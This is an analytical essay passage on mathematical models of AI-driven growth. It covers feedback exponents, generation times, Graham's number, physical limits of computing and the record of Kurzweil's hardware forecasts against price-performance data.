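### The feedback exponent

Economists and AI researchers often write the general case as

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability, k is a constant, and r is the feedback exponent, which measures how strongly current capability raises the rate of improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If r is 2, doubling A quadruples the rate. In the subjective-year argument, r is 2, because ds/dt = 0.35s².

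In the next table, A always starts at 1, and k is 0.35 per year, so that A would double in two years if it kept growing at its initial percentage rate.

| r | Kind of growth | Years for ten doublings | Years until infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | about 2,950 | never |
| 0.5 | Square of time | 179 | never |
| 0.9 | Tenth power of time | 29 | never |
| 1 | Exponential | 20 | never |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 14 | 29 |
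| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2.88 | 2.89 |

A eventually becomes infinite if and only if r exceeds 1, but the early part of the curve changes smoothly as r passes that value. When r is 1.1, each set of ten doublings takes half as long as the one before. When r is 0.9, it takes twice as long. An observer who saw only the first few doublings would have trouble telling whether growth was heading for a singularity or whether the doublings would keep getting slower.

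### An exponent from the economics of research

The most common way to derive r comes from a theory that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Economists call it semi-endogenous growth theory. Research inside the economy produces the growth, but the long-run pace depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is greater than zero and allows for ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of technology makes the next doubling take 2^β times as long with the same number of researchers.

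With a constant number of researchers, r in this equation is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so technology grows more slowly than an exponential. Steady exponential growth requires an expanding workforce. If the workforce grows by 4 per cent a year, technology's growth rate settles at 4λ/β per cent a year.

AI changes the result because technology can then produce researchers. Ord describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues from 2026 in which AI does research as well as a human, and A stands for the efficiency of the AI software. The AI workforce is the amount of computing hardware, C, multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

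dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the hardware stays fixed, this is the general equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Doubling efficiency multiplies the output of the research workforce by 2^λ and makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β.

The subjective-year argument is the special case in which no work is wasted (λ = 1) and ideas never get harder to find (β = 0), which gives the r of 2 found above. If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last, β is 1 and r falls to 1. Economic theory therefore expresses two of the essay's hidden assumptions as numbers that one can try to estimate.

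λ also depends on whether the extra labour comes from more researchers or faster ones. A thousand copies of a researcher may duplicate one another's work, whereas one researcher running a thousand times as fast can build on its own earlier work. If efficiency gains are used to make AI researchers faster, λ could be close to 1 even though it is lower for human teams. The formula also leaves out fixed building times, and it assumes that AI has already replaced human researchers.

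Ord also cautions that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, while the intelligence of each worker stays the same. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. That is plausible if the other assumptions hold, but if experiments or factories limit progress, the model could just as easily be too optimistic.

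### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation with A^r, all growth that is faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is a quirk of the formula. He starts from the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), in which the rate of improvement can depend on capability in any way, as long as it stays positive. The time needed for a small gain dA is dA/f(A), so the total time to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

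t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral has a finite value, capability becomes infinite at the time equal to that value. If the integral grows without limit, there is no singularity. For example, the integral is 1/A₀ when f(A) = A², which is finite, but when f(A) = A it is the logarithm of A, which has no upper limit.

If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so capability grows double exponentially, faster than any exponential. But the integral of 1/f(A) is log(log A), which increases very slowly but without bound, so capability remains finite at every date.

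In the subjective-year argument, successive doublings take 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, and the total never passes four years. Under a rule like A log A, they take roughly 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 years and so on. The first ten take about 5.9 years, the first hundred 10.4 and the first thousand 15. The doubling time shrinks towards zero in both series, but only the halving series has a finite sum. So a shrinking doubling time is not enough to show that growth is heading for a singularity.

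The threshold for a singularity is very fine. Raising the logarithm in A log A to any power greater than 1 produces a singularity. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) instead gives triple exponential growth without a singularity, and one can keep multiplying by further nested logarithms without producing one.

Kurzweil looked at some of the same equations in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. If dW/dt = W^a with a greater than 1, knowledge W becomes infinite at a finite date. The same happens with dW/dt = C^W for any C above 1, which is the form the subjective-year argument takes when written in terms of accumulated research. His preferred equation, dW/dt = W + W ln W, behaves like the A log A case.

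According to Ord, Kurzweil defended this choice in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, saying he found it hard to explain how "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing" could come "from a finite world". The objection is sound against a literal infinity, but a double exponential also outgrows any finite world, only somewhat later, so finiteness is not a reason to prefer it to a hyperbola. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. A hyperbola could still describe many orders of magnitude of growth accurately before it fails, just as an exponential can describe the first part of an S-curve.

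A better defence of A log A would explain where the logarithm comes from. Kurzweil had proposed a network effect, and Ord independently arrived at the same idea, with AI researchers as the members of the network. Both present the effect as a possibility, not a measured result. Duplicated work or harder problems would easily outweigh such a weak effect, so this middle ground would be unlikely if the equations above were complete.

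### Generation time

A more basic fault is that the equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a company trains an AI system, uses it in research for a while and then trains a better one. Ord calls the calendar time for one such cycle the "generation time", a term from fields such as the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Yudkowsky's 2013 account of the first nuclear reactor shows how much generation time can matter. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago let the reaction run with each generation of neutrons 0.06 per cent larger than the last, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. A small fraction of the neutrons emerged only after a delay, and without them the reaction could not sustain itself. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same growth per generation, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

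When improvement comes in steps, a fixed generation time rules out a singularity, because only a finite number of steps fit between now and any date, and capability is finite after each one. The rule f(A) = A² gives a singularity in the continuous equation but double exponential growth in fixed steps. Even f(A) = e^A only produces a tower of exponentials, one level taller at each step.

Ord's main theorem is that growth in steps has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability (A) eventually passes every finite level. The size of the steps hardly matters. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. Shortening the nth generation to 1/n^1.01 years produces a singularity, even if each generation adds only 1/n to A.

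The theorem explains why three months of building time made such a difference to the four-year sum. The halving series has a finite sum because the generation time falls to zero, and any minimum generation time prevents that. Ord recounts that Moravec found the corresponding threshold for chips. Machine speed that rises with the square of the generation number is enough to produce a singularity, even though this is slower than exponential growth, but speed that rises in direct proportion to the generation number is not enough.

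A minimum building time for each round rules out a singularity, but growth could still be faster than exponential. The minimum limits the number of rounds more securely than it limits the gain from each one. In the repaired example, each round doubles the speed no matter how long the researchers have to think. But researchers running at 1,024 times human speed would have 256 subjective years to plan during every three months of building. If they used that time to design a machine that was more than a small step ahead, each round could bring a larger gain than the last. How much they could plan without new experimental results is uncertain.

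Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that feeds a model its instructions and tools, in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Quick changes like rewriting the scaffold affect only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so he expects their gains to run out if the slower parts stay the same.

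In the sequence he considers plausible, capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. The generation time then nears its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off. In the column with three months of building, growth follows the first part of this path, and the doubling time falls from 2.25 years to about three months.

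### What A measures

The meaning of r also depends on how one measures capability. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual ranking system for players. An Elo rating is in effect the logarithm of a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds. This means r would be 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the odds scale, and no experiment could determine which was correct.

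Whether there is a singularity depends less on the scale of measurement, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. The exception is a measure with a maximum, such as reliability. If a machine's average time between mistakes on one type of task goes to infinity, its reliability on that task only reaches 100 per cent. Similarly, AI software could become far more efficient and still be poor at work whose answers nobody can check automatically.

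All this makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. If some measure of capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow as an exponential of t squared, the curve that Kurzweil printed in 2001, which never becomes infinite. But a reader of the economic models who saw only those three months might conclude that growth was hyperbolic. The test for a singularity depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so an r above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion but not proof.

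Ord therefore suggests that it may be good policy to require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. He also warns against taking much comfort from the absence of a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

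## Graham's number and the physical limits of growth

In Yudkowsky's halving series, computing speed passes every finite number, including Graham's number, within four years. Graham's number is a whole number with a short definition, but the observable universe is far too small to hold its digits. Exponential and double exponential growth also pass it eventually, but only after times too long to write down.

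### A bound made larger to simplify it

Graham's number comes from Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a structure must be before some pattern becomes unavoidable. The problem concerns an n-dimensional cube in which a red or blue line joins every pair of corners. In low dimensions, one can colour the lines so that no four corners in the same plane have all six of their connecting lines in one colour. In high enough dimensions this is impossible, and the problem is to find the lowest dimension where it becomes impossible.

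In 1971 the mathematicians Ronald Graham and Bruce Rothschild proved that such a dimension exists and gave an upper bound for it. Martin Gardner wanted to describe the result in his mathematical column in *Scientific American*, but he and Graham agreed that the bound was too complicated. According to *Large Numbers* (Munafo, 2026), an online guide to the subject, they made up a larger number that was easier to define, since any number larger than an upper bound is also an upper bound. Gardner published the new number in 1977, and it is what people usually mean by "Graham's number".

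The true answer to Graham's problem could be small. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Who Can Name the Bigger Number?*, reported that mathematicians thought it was 6. In 2008 Jerome Barkley showed that it is at least 13, and others have since found upper bounds far below Graham's number. The original bound was what Graham could prove, not his estimate of the answer.

### Building the number

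In 1928 the mathematician Wilhelm Ackermann constructed an endless series of arithmetic operations, each of which repeats the one before it. Multiplication is repeated addition, exponentiation is repeated multiplication, and the series goes on from there. The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised a compact notation for these operations. One arrow means exponentiation, and each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation:

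3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

3↑↑4 = 3↑(3↑↑3) = 3^7,625,597,484,987

The double arrow builds a tower of exponents, and the number after it gives the tower's height. A tower of three 3s is small enough to print, but adding a fourth 3 produces a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. By comparison, the number of Planck volumes (the smallest volume physicists usually discuss) in the observable universe has only 186 digits.

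Three arrows repeat the double arrow:

3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3) = 3↑↑7,625,597,484,987

3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s. Tim Urban's Wait But Why post *From 1,000,000 to Graham's Number* points out that if each 3 were two centimetres high, the written tower would reach the Sun. Just four of those 3s, eight centimetres of the tower, make 3↑↑4.

Four arrows give the first of the 64 layers of Graham's number:

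g₁ = 3↑↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3)

g₁ is an entry in a list that starts with 3, where every later entry is a tower of 3s as high as the value of the entry before. The second entry is therefore 7,625,597,484,987, and the third, 3↑↑↑3, is the tower that reaches the Sun. The value of that third entry is the position of g₁ in the list.

The second layer, g₂, is two 3s with g₁ arrows between them. The third layer, g₃, has g₂ arrows, and so on up to g₆₄, which is Graham's number.

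Wait But Why writes that Graham's number "iterates on the concept of iterations". The result of each layer sets the number of arrows in the next, so each layer uses a stronger operation as well as producing a larger number. With compound interest, only the balance grows.

### The number in Yudkowsky's essay

Yudkowsky described Graham's number in *Staring into the Singularity*, the essay that set out the halving series. In a passage Munafo attributes to the essay, Yudkowsky writes that he can describe the number but cannot properly appreciate it, and that it is far larger than most people's conception of infinity and was larger than his own. When he announced the essay, Yudkowsky said it aimed to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". Graham's number suits that purpose because it is exactly defined but people still can't picture it.

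Yudkowsky built up to Graham's number in stages, and Munafo turned these into a scale. People can visualise 27 objects. They can't visualise 7.6 trillion, but they can understand the figure, which is of the same order as the number of cells in a human body. Nobody can understand 3↑↑↑3 as a quantity, but people can still visualise the procedure for computing it, which is to keep raising 3 to the power of the last result. They can understand the procedure for g₁ but can't visualise it. Munafo suggests that people can't even understand the procedure for Graham's number.

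The scale describes what people can imagine, and it is a good reason not to trust intuition about large numbers. It doesn't help with forecasting, because a process can be impossible to picture and still be easy to calculate. For example, finding the number of digits in 3↑↑4 takes one multiplication, and mathematicians have calculated that Graham's number ends in 2464195387.

### How long each growth law would take

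In the next table every quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one year. The laws differ only in what happens afterwards.

| Growth law | Time to pass 3↑↑3 | Time to pass 3↑↑4 | Time to pass 3↑↑5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 + t | 7.6 trillion years | 3↑↑4 years | 3↑↑5 years |
| Exponential, 2^t | 42.8 years | 12 trillion years | a number of years with 3.6 trillion digits |
| Double exponential, 2^(2^t − 1) | 5.5 years | 43.5 years | 12 trillion years |
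| Triple exponential, 2^(2^(2^t − 1) − 1) | 2.7 years | 5.5 years | 43.5 years |
| Hyperbolic, 2/(2 − t) | just under 2 years | just under 2 years | just under 2 years |

Each extra exponential in the growth law moves the figures about one column to the right, while any realistic change in the growth rate has a much smaller effect. A quantity that doubled every day instead of every year would take 33 billion years to pass 3↑↑4, more than twice the age of the universe. Double exponential growth from the same start would pass it in 43.5 years.

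The growth rate still matters among functions of the same form. Kurzweil's fitted formula for computing is also a double exponential, but it grows far more slowly than the law in the table. It gives 3↑↑3 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2013. It would pass 3↑↑4 around the year 4100 and would need about 7 × 10^14 years to pass 3↑↑5.

None of the models that Kurzweil, Moravec and Ord describe compounds the way Graham's number does, even though people often call AI self-improvement "recursive". Kurzweil's second model has two exponentials, one of them from spending. If some other quantity also made the growth rate of spending rise exponentially, there would be three. Each such layer adds only one exponential, whereas 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s.

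Ord's tower of exponentials goes further, gaining a level at each step and growing roughly as the double arrow describes. If each step took three months, capability would pass 3↑↑4 within a year. But it would take about 1.9 trillion years to pass 3↑↑↑3, and would still be nowhere near g₁. To grow like the triple arrow, a process would need each result to determine how many exponentials the next step adds. Nobody has proposed how better computers or better researchers could cause that, so Graham's number is only an illustration here.

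The hyperbolic law passes Graham's number only because it divides by a quantity that shrinks to zero at the end of the second year, which makes it pass every finite number before then. It reaches 3↑↑3 about eight microseconds before the end, and passes 3↑↑4, g₁ and Graham's number in the time that remains. This is a good reason to stop using the equation well before the two years are up, since the division by a vanishing quantity doesn't suggest that anything real would follow the equation that far.

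### Heat, energy and the speed of computation

Aaronson uses human population to show why exponential growth has to end. When he wrote, the population was doubling about every forty years. At that rate and at seventy kilograms a person, people would make up the entire mass of the Earth by 3750, after about 44 doublings, so population growth has to slow long before then. Aaronson likewise concluded that exponential growth in computing power "can't continue forever", though he thought it might last long enough for computers to overtake the human brain.

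Heat is one limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Kurzweil's formula gives 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2049. If each calculation erased a single bit, the machine would give off about 290 kilowatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, it would use $1,000 of electricity every day and a half. A real calculation on an ordinary chip erases many bits, so the true figure would be higher.

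In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil relies on reversible computing to get past the heat problem. Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation reversibly, by keeping enough information to run the steps backwards. However, the machine has to store its intermediate results or spend time undoing them. Kurzweil's forecast for 2049 therefore appears to need more than another doubling or two of the existing kind of chip.

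Energy still limits the speed of reversible computers. In 1962 the biophysicist Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with Planck's constant, h, and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50, bits per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd refined the argument in 2000. A system with energy E needs at least h/4E of time to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. If the whole mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as energy, it can perform at most 4mc²/h, or about 5 × 10^50, operations per second.

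Nobody could use a computer at that limit in any ordinary sense, because all of its matter would have turned into energy and it would resemble a nuclear explosion. Kurzweil reviews Lloyd's calculation in his book and uses a lower figure, about 10^42 calculations per second, for a kilogram of matter that stays cold. That is still 10^17 times the roughly 10^25 calculations per second that $1,000 would buy in 2047 under his formula.

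### When Kurzweil's formula would reach the limits

His formula reaches 10^42 calculations per second for $1,000 around 2078 and Lloyd's limit for one kilogram around 2090. If a $1,000 computer weighs about a kilogram, both dates are earlier than his verbal estimate, which put the limits beyond this century.

A larger computer would not delay the limit much, because the formula grows as a double exponential. If $1,000 bought a tonne of computing matter, the formula would reach the limit in 2094, and if it bought the mass of the Earth, in 2118. With the doubling time fixed at 1.2 years, the one-kilogram computer would not reach Lloyd's limit until about 2165, which fits Kurzweil's verbal estimate better than his formula does.

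In 2002 Lloyd extended the calculation to the observable universe, estimating that it could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations on about 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. Reaching 10^120 from one operation takes fewer than 400 doublings. Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 would buy that many operations per second by about 2152, so the formula has to fail almost 2,000 years before it would pass 3↑↑4. All of these physical quantities, from the limit on a kilogram's computing speed to the number of Planck volumes in the universe, lie between 3↑↑3 and 3↑↑4, the second and third numbers in Graham's construction.

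Counting operations leaves out improvements in method, which can achieve more with the same number of operations. For example, mathematicians found the last digits of Graham's number with a little number theory, although no computer could ever carry out the construction itself. Limits on operations limit Kurzweil's measure of computing power, but they don't translate directly into limits on intelligence.

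Counting a memory's possible states instead of its bits does not bring Graham's number much closer. A memory of 10^90 bits has 2^(10^90) possible states, which is far more than 3↑↑4 but less than 3↑↑5. Munafo similarly notes that the number of ways to shuffle every particle in the known universe can be written as a tower of only four or five exponents.

### The halving series and the Planck time

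The speed of light would constrain the halving series before it reached its four-year limit. The first doubling takes about 63 million seconds. By the 62nd, the researchers would have to finish their two subjective years of work in less time than light takes to cross one centimetre. A signal could not cross a computer wider than that before the round ended. The researchers could shrink the computer, but they would have to keep halving its width with each doubling.

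After 170 doublings, the time for the next one falls below the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds. The calculation is short:

63 million seconds ÷ 2^170 = about 4.2 × 10^−44 seconds

Physicists expect effects of quantum gravity to become important at the scale of the Planck time, and they have no established theory that covers it. They don't know whether time comes in units of this length, so the Planck time is not a proven minimum duration for an event. But nothing in known physics supports the assumption that a computer could do two years of research in so short a time.

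A machine that started at 10^16 operations per second per kilogram, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, would reach Lloyd's limit earlier still, after about 115 doublings. The 62nd, 115th and 170th doublings all fall within the last fraction of a nanosecond before the four-year mark, so a limit somewhere among them would do almost nothing to delay the explosion.

### Growth without any limit

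In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil suggests that a future civilisation might escape the limits of this universe by creating other universes or spreading into existing ones, which he calls conceivable but speculative. He says its intelligence could then exceed "any specific finite level", as singularities in mathematical functions do.

This blurs the difference between growing without limit and becoming infinite in finite time. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any finite level, as does adding one a year, but only a finite-time singularity exceeds every finite level before a fixed date. New universes might remove the ceiling on growth, but they would not make it infinitely fast. They would also help little in reaching the numbers above. At 10^120 operations per universe, the number of universes needed to perform 3↑↑4 operations would still have about 3.6 trillion digits.

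Lloyd's limit for a kilogram is about 5 × 10^34 times one brain's worth of computing, so the fact that every exponential must end is a weak objection to a forecast for the next few decades. But Lloyd's figure, like Graham's number, is an upper bound. Engineering problems or cost could stop computing from improving at a level many powers of ten lower.

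## The record of computing hardware

Kurzweil's main evidence for the Law of Accelerating Returns is a graph of 49 machines. For each one, he plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. They range from the punched-card equipment of the early US censuses to the personal computer on which he dictated his 2001 essay. The machines in between include a wartime code-breaking machine, the vacuum-tube computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, and the transistor computers used in the first space launches.

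The machines cover all five of Kurzweil's paradigms, and the points curve upward on a logarithmic scale. He derived his shrinking doubling times and his formula for the growth of computing from these points.

He calls the machines "famous" and gives no other rule for choosing them. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post that extends the graph to 2016, describes each dot as the frontier of price-performance in its day. Plotting the frontier makes sense for showing what the best engineers could achieve. But machines often become famous because they were ahead of their time, and historians have less reason to remember the ones that fell below the line, so the graph probably makes progress look smoother than it was.

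The earliest machines are also hard to rate in instructions per second. The tabulator that Herman Hollerith built for the 1890 census could count people in categories, but it could not subtract, multiply or divide. In a government test it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, about one every two seconds. That is about half a calculation per second only if processing one card counts as one calculation.

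### Two independent records

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices, all those for which he could find basic price and performance data, with a person using pencil and paper. One unit of computing power is roughly the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. He calculated costs by spreading each machine's price over its working life and adding estimated running costs. On this measure, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006.

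Nearly all of that fall came after the early 1940s. Before the Second World War, the best machines were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person working by hand. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of the five events at a public contest in Tokyo. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, although the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

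Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended this approach to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. They matched processors' scores on standard benchmark tests to their release prices. They also used data from the research group Epoch AI to add graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once and now run most AI systems. The table converts the annual rates in both studies into doubling times for comparison with Kurzweil's.

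| Series | Period | Years for price-performance to double |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, famous machines | 1910 to 1950 | 3 |
| | 1950 to 1966 | 2 |
| | 1990s | about 1 |
| Nordhaus, median machine | 1900–39 to 1940s | 13 |
| | 1940s to 1950s | 1.8 |
| | 1950s to 1960s | 1.6 |
| | 1960s to 1970s | 2.2 |
| | 1970s to 1980s | 2.4 |
| | 1980s to 1990s | 0.9 |
| | 1990s to 2000–06 | 1.1 |
| Coyle and Hampton, ordinary processors | 2000 to 2005 | 1.5 |
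| | 2005 to 2015 | 3.4 |
| | 2015 to 2022 | 21 |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2006 to 2015 | 2.1 |
| | 2015 to 2022 | 3.7 |

The largest disagreement is about the years before 1950. Part of it comes from comparing the best machines with the median one, since the best can improve while the typical office still uses an adding machine. The early data are also poor. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the figures for only 12 reasonably reliable, and he warns of large errors in all data before 1945. The first stage of Kurzweil's acceleration, in which the doubling time falls from three years to two, therefore depends on the least reliable data.

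Nordhaus agrees with Kurzweil that price-performance doubled about once a year in the 1990s. But the doubling time lengthened between the 1960s and the 1980s before it dropped sharply, whereas in Kurzweil's formula it shrinks steadily throughout.

Since about 2005, the price-performance of computing has taken longer to double. The 21-year figure for ordinary processors exaggerates the slowdown, because it averages four benchmarks, including one on which the cost of computing rose. On the two benchmarks that measure how much work a whole chip gets through, price-performance doubled in about six or seven years. GPUs improved faster, but they too took longer to double after 2015 than before. Coyle and Hampton also calculated doubling times for the two kinds of chip combined, which range from under four years to 16, depending on how much of the world's computing they assign to GPUs.

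The paper describes the cost of computing as still falling rapidly, which is fair by the standards of most industries. But GPU buyers after 2015 got only about 20 per cent more speed for the same money each year, whereas in the 1990s the speed doubled yearly.

This slowdown does not contradict the statistical tests in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, which found that doubling times had shrunk over the long run. That study gives prices in 2004 dollars, so its data probably end around when the slowdown began. Computing improved at an increasing rate over the twentieth century as a whole, but the rate then stopped increasing.

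### Did $1,000 buy a brain's worth of computing in 2023?

In 2001 Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's computing capacity, around 2023. In 2005 he lowered the estimate to 10^16 and kept the date, but neither forecast came true.

His own later data are enough to show this. The newest machine on the chart in his 2024 book is Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip that customers rent. He rates it at about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in late 2022 at $1,599, offered buyers somewhat more speed per dollar. The table uses Nvidia's figures for the card's peak speed.

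| Hardware and number format | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 32-bit | 5 × 10^13 | 190 times |
| TPU v5e, 8-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 | 77 times |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 24 times |
| RTX 4090, 4-bit | 8 × 10^14 | 12 times |

Computing speed depends heavily on the number format. A 32-bit number carries about seven decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Circuits for short numbers are smaller and faster, and AI programs often work nearly as well with them. Short formats are arguably fairer for comparisons with Kurzweil's brain estimate, because it counts signals between neurons, which no one thinks are accurate to seven digits.

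Inflation makes less difference. US consumer prices rose by roughly 70 per cent between 2001 and 2023, so the $1,000 in the first forecast was equivalent to about $1,700 by its target date. With that adjustment and 4-bit numbers, the card reaches 1.4 × 10^15, still only a seventh of the forecast figure. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer and assumes that the card runs at its peak speed, which real programs rarely achieve. The next model, the RTX 5090, came out in January 2025 at $1,999 and offered almost exactly the same 32-bit speed per dollar at list price.

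The 2001 forecast looks much better if it already includes the hundredfold discount that Kurzweil expected for neural-network calculations. In that case, he was forecasting about 2 × 10^14 ordinary calculations per second for 2023. In 2001 dollars, the RTX 4090 performs 9 × 10^13 in 32-bit arithmetic, about half that. On this reading, he was nearly right about ordinary computing but wrong about the discount, since moving from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers made the card's arithmetic only eight times cheaper. But the appendix to his 2005 book repeats the date without mentioning any discount, so this reading does not make the later forecast more accurate.

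Kurzweil has always said that errors of this size move his dates by only a few years. Going from 1.3 × 10^14 to 10^16 takes a little over six doublings. At the sixteen-month doubling time in his 2024 book, that would take about eight years, and the forecast would come true in the early 2030s. At the rate GPUs have improved since 2015, it would take 23 years.

The sixteen-month figure also depends on a change of number format, which can make the trend look faster. Kurzweil's formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000. Measured from there to the RTX 4090, price-performance doubled every 19 months in 32-bit arithmetic and every 16 months in 8-bit arithmetic. People running AI programs do benefit from the shorter format, but engineers can halve the length of a number only a few more times before reaching a single bit.

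### What replaced faster clocks

In 2001 Kurzweil explained that under Moore's law, computing power quadrupled every two years. Each time, engineers fitted twice as many transistors onto a chip, and the circuits also ran twice as fast because the electrons had less far to travel.

The second benefit depended on a regularity called Dennard scaling. As transistors shrank, each one used less power, so a chip of a given size gave off about the same heat however many transistors it held. This broke down around 2004, and clock speeds stalled because faster chips would have produced more heat than anyone could cheaply remove. Transistors had been shrinking on schedule until shortly before then. According to measurements in *Moore's Law, past and future*, transistor density doubled every 2.2 years between 1994 and 2002.

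Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Coyle and Hampton track the effect using two kinds of benchmark score. A "speed" score measures how quickly a computer finishes one task, and a "rate" score measures how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Speed scores began to improve more slowly around 2005, but rate scores kept up their old pace for another ten years.

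GPUs contain many small processors that work in parallel. From around 2010, researchers increasingly used them for machine learning, which consists largely of simple arithmetic that can be split among those processors. Google then designed its TPUs specifically for the matrix calculations in AI programs. Because so many processors working at once need a lot of data, manufacturers began to stack memory chips and place them right beside the processor chip.

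Yudkowsky's halving series assumes that faster chips mean faster thinkers. A chip with twice as many cores can run twice as many AI researchers, but it makes each of them think faster only if a single mind's computation can be split across cores. Neural networks split up well, but only to a point, because each layer needs the output of the one before. Part of the recent hardware progress would therefore add more researchers, who might duplicate each other's work, rather than make each one faster.

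In 2001, Kurzweil had instead thought it "obvious" that the sixth paradigm would be three-dimensional computing. His leading example was circuits made of carbon nanotubes, and he wrote that one cubic inch of them would be a million times more powerful than the human brain. About a year later, he said on the website Edge that molecular computing would arrive in 10 or 15 years, well before Moore's law ran out.

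Nanotube circuits did not replace silicon. In 2019 a team at MIT built a working microprocessor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors, when an ordinary processor had billions of silicon ones. Kurzweil was partly right about three-dimensional circuits, since he listed three-dimensional silicon among the alternatives and memory chips are now stacked in layers. But processors still mostly use a single layer of silicon transistors, which puts them in his fifth paradigm.

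### Cheaper computing and larger budgets

The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster than anything in the tables above. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had risen four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Part of this growth comes from increased spending, whereas Kurzweil's curve measures how much computing a fixed sum will buy. The growth is therefore not simply a continuation of the curve, although people sometimes present it as one.

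Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Better price-performance in 32-bit arithmetic contributes a factor of about 1.2, the rate for GPUs after 2015. The eightfold saving from shorter numbers contributes about another 1.2 if it is spread over ten years. Together they increase the amount of computing a dollar buys about 1.5-fold each year. The remaining factor of three must come from buying more chips or running them for longer. By this rough calculation, cheaper computing accounts for only about a quarter of the growth, measured in doublings.

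The growth that comes from spending can't last very long. If a training run costs $100 million and the cost triples every year, it reaches $1 trillion after a little over eight years. Growth could then continue only as fast as computing gets cheaper, unless developers find ways to do more with the same amount of computing.

The economic loop in Kurzweil's law correctly predicts rising budgets. But in his second model the extra spending also makes price-performance improve faster, and in the years up to 2022 it improved more slowly.

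Extra money may even have raised the cost of computing for a time. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar uses, along with the pandemic's chip shortages, is one reason the cost rose on one of their benchmarks after 2015. This is plausible because chip factories, memory plants and power stations take years to build, and until they are ready, extra demand mostly raises prices. Competition affects prices too. Quality-adjusted prices for cloud computing in the UK fell fastest in late 2013, when new firms entered the market, and that fall would look like technical progress on a price-performance chart.

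### Was Moore's law ever true?

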